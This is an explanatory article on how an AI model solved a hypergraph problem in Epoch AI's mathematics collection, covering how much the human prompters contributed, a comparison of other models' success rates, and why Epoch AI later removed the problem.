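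The third prompt contributed more. The model's first answer had already met the conditions of the full problem, which asks for less than Brian and Larson's conjecture. In its second answer, the model worked out the growth rate of the four-block construction but didn't mention joining more blocks. Barreto and Price then gave it the paper and asked, "How far up can you push the constant?" They didn't name the conjectured value, but the model took it from the paper and gave a construction that reaches it.

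The paper could also have supplied part of the method. Brian and Larson's proof of the upper bound uses reciprocals of binomial coefficients as weights, and so does the model's general frame. However, the four-block frame in the first answer is a special case of the general frame, and the model produced it before Barreto and Price sent the link. The paper may still have been in the model's training data, since Brian and Larson made it public in 2019. The transcript contains the model's answers but not its reasoning, so it doesn't show where the weights came from.

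In their last request, Barreto and Price asked the model for a report detailed enough to "stand up to the scrutiny of a standard journal review process". They told it to leave out most of Brian and Larson's paper, prove the growth rate of the lower bound, and explain how to generate witnesses in practice. So the model also wrote the first full account of its own proof. The description of *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* divides the credit the same way and calls Barreto and Price the "prompters".

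### Did the prompts lead the model to the answer?

A reader commenting under Epoch AI's announcement compares the case to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unintended cues. The reader suspects that Barreto and Price, together with Brian, who had formulated the problem, found the right sequence of prompts.

The transcript gives little support to this comparison. Barreto and Price sent three prompts before the model had an argument for the conjecture. They did not suggest a construction, correct an error or choose between approaches in any of them. Their only reaction to the mathematics was "Great!" after the first answer.

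Even so, people had done important work before the conversation began. Brian and Larson had defined H(n), found the bound k_n and proved the upper bound that makes the model's construction the best possible to leading order. Brian and other mathematicians also suspected that the lower bound was the weaker one, and Brian wrote the problem accordingly, so the model didn't have to decide which bound to try to improve.

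Epoch AI describes a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas come unambiguously from the AI. In August 2026 it credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a finite group with about ten million elements, because one of the people who solved it said the line between the human and AI reasoning was unclear. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where people actively direct an AI that is instrumental in finding the solution.

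Epoch AI still labels the hypergraph problem "Solved (AI)" on its page. The label is easy to justify for the full problem, which the model solved in reply to a single prompt. The proof of the conjecture involved more human direction, since Barreto and Price chose the goal, but the mathematical ideas again came from the model.

### Other people and other models

Geby Jaff obtained another solution from an AI model shortly after Barreto and Price, according to Epoch AI. The organisation then finished its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and runs it on a problem, and tested six more models. It ran each of them four times:

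| Model | Company | Successful attempts out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | Anthropic | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 0 |

"xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much reasoning a model does. Epoch AI ran the last three models to find out which model was the first able to solve the problem. It couldn't include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already withdrawn.

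Four attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would fail all four about 32% of the time. But the three newer models succeeded in 5 of their 12 attempts, and the three older ones in none. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, all five successes would have come from the newer models only about 2% of the time.

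In earlier attempts through the ordinary chat apps, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both failed the full problem, according to an archived version of Epoch AI's problem page. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on the collection's editorial board, expects progress to be uneven. In comments published by Epoch AI, he predicts that each new generation of models will bring new classes of problems within reach, with long quiet periods in between.

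These runs make it unlikely that Barreto and Price just had one lucky conversation. But they are evidence only about the full problem, because Epoch AI didn't check whether the other models could then write a self-contained proof of the general result. GPT-5.4 Pro is therefore the only one of these models known to have proved the conjecture.

### How hard did the problem look beforehand?

Brian gave Epoch AI an assessment of the problem when contributing it:

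| Question | Brian's estimate |
|---|---|
| How many mathematicians know the problem well? | About 10 |
| How many have made a serious attempt to solve it? | 5–10 |
| How long would an expert need? | 1–3 months |
| How notable would a solution be? | Moderately interesting |
| Where could it appear? | A standard specialty journal |
| Would it lead to more interesting mathematics? | Fairly likely |
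| How likely is it that the problem can be solved as stated? | 95–99% |

The time estimate is how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. According to Epoch AI, most contributors warned that such estimates might be no better than noise. Across the pilot collection, the estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the number of mathematicians who had tried a problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. By both measures, the hypergraph problem was towards the easier end.

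Epoch AI notes that Brian and Larson tried and failed to prove their conjecture in 2019 and several times later. The estimate of one to three months may therefore have been too low, or they may never have worked on it for that long without interruption.

### Was the approach new?

After confirming the solution, Brian told Epoch AI that he had "previously wondered if the AI's approach might be possible" but that it had seemed hard to work out. "Now I see that it works out perfectly," he said. So at least one mathematician had already thought of the general approach, and the model's contribution was to find numbers that make it work.

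Much of the proof has precedents in Brian and Larson's trees and in the weights of their upper bound. The new step was to join any number of blocks at once without exceeding the budget. The proof is short, but nobody had found it in seven years.

In comments published by Epoch AI, Daniel Litt, another member of the editorial board, asks of problems about breaking records whether a model has done something new or has only scaled up existing ideas or computing power. The proof of the conjecture doesn't depend on computing power, because the general frame comes from a formula that a person can check by hand.

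The novelty of the ideas is a matter of degree. Epoch AI said in advance, in its pilot post, that a solution would count for much less if it relied on an existing result that already contained most of the solution. It would not discount a solution in which an AI adapted known results in new ways, because much of mathematics advances that way. The hypergraph proof is of the second kind, since no earlier construction had improved the leading term.

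Brian also valued the outcome itself. Matching upper and lower bounds, he said, "are quite good for Ramsey-theoretic problems".

### Why Epoch AI removed the problem

On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI expanded its collection to 50 problems and removed the hypergraph problem. According to its record of changes, it had decided that, "in hindsight", the problem did not meet its minimum bar for notability. It adds on the problem page that this was true regardless of what the AI's solution contained, so the shortness of the proof was not the reason.

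The removal changed how much the solution counts as a sign of progress on notable mathematics. It didn't end a test that was still in use, because Epoch AI retires every problem once it is solved. Later models could look up the solution.

Epoch AI gives no detailed reason, but its definition of the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", suggests one. A problem in this tier should be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams should have worked on it. Brian and Larson posed the hypergraph problem in 2019, so it was only seven years old. It is also debatable whether two independent teams had worked on it. Page, who found the best earlier construction, was Brian's student, and the others interested in the problem had mostly corresponded with Brian or worked on related questions about series.

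The mathematicians who contributed problems to the pilot rated the problems' notability themselves. For the full collection, an editorial board reviewed submissions against the minimum bar. The hypergraph problem entered during the pilot and left when Epoch AI launched the full collection.

The decision is in some tension with one aim of the project. In the pilot post, Epoch AI described the collection as a way to record how interesting problems are before anyone solves them, so that people couldn't change the standard afterwards. It later said that downgrading a problem after a solution would be disappointing. The decision came four months after the solution, so it is open to the criticism that it changed the standard, even if the ten-year rule supports it.

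Epoch AI's removal of the problem conflicts less with Brian's original rating than it seems to. Brian expected a solution to be moderately interesting and publishable in a specialty journal, and never presented the problem as a major one. Epoch AI didn't dispute that the result was publishable. In March 2026 it had removed a different problem for failing to meet the lower standard of publishability.

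### The planned paper

Brian plans to write up the solution for publication, possibly with further results based on the model's ideas. Barreto and Price can choose to be coauthors. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In late November, Epoch AI's page still described it as planned and linked only to the transcript and the model's write-up.
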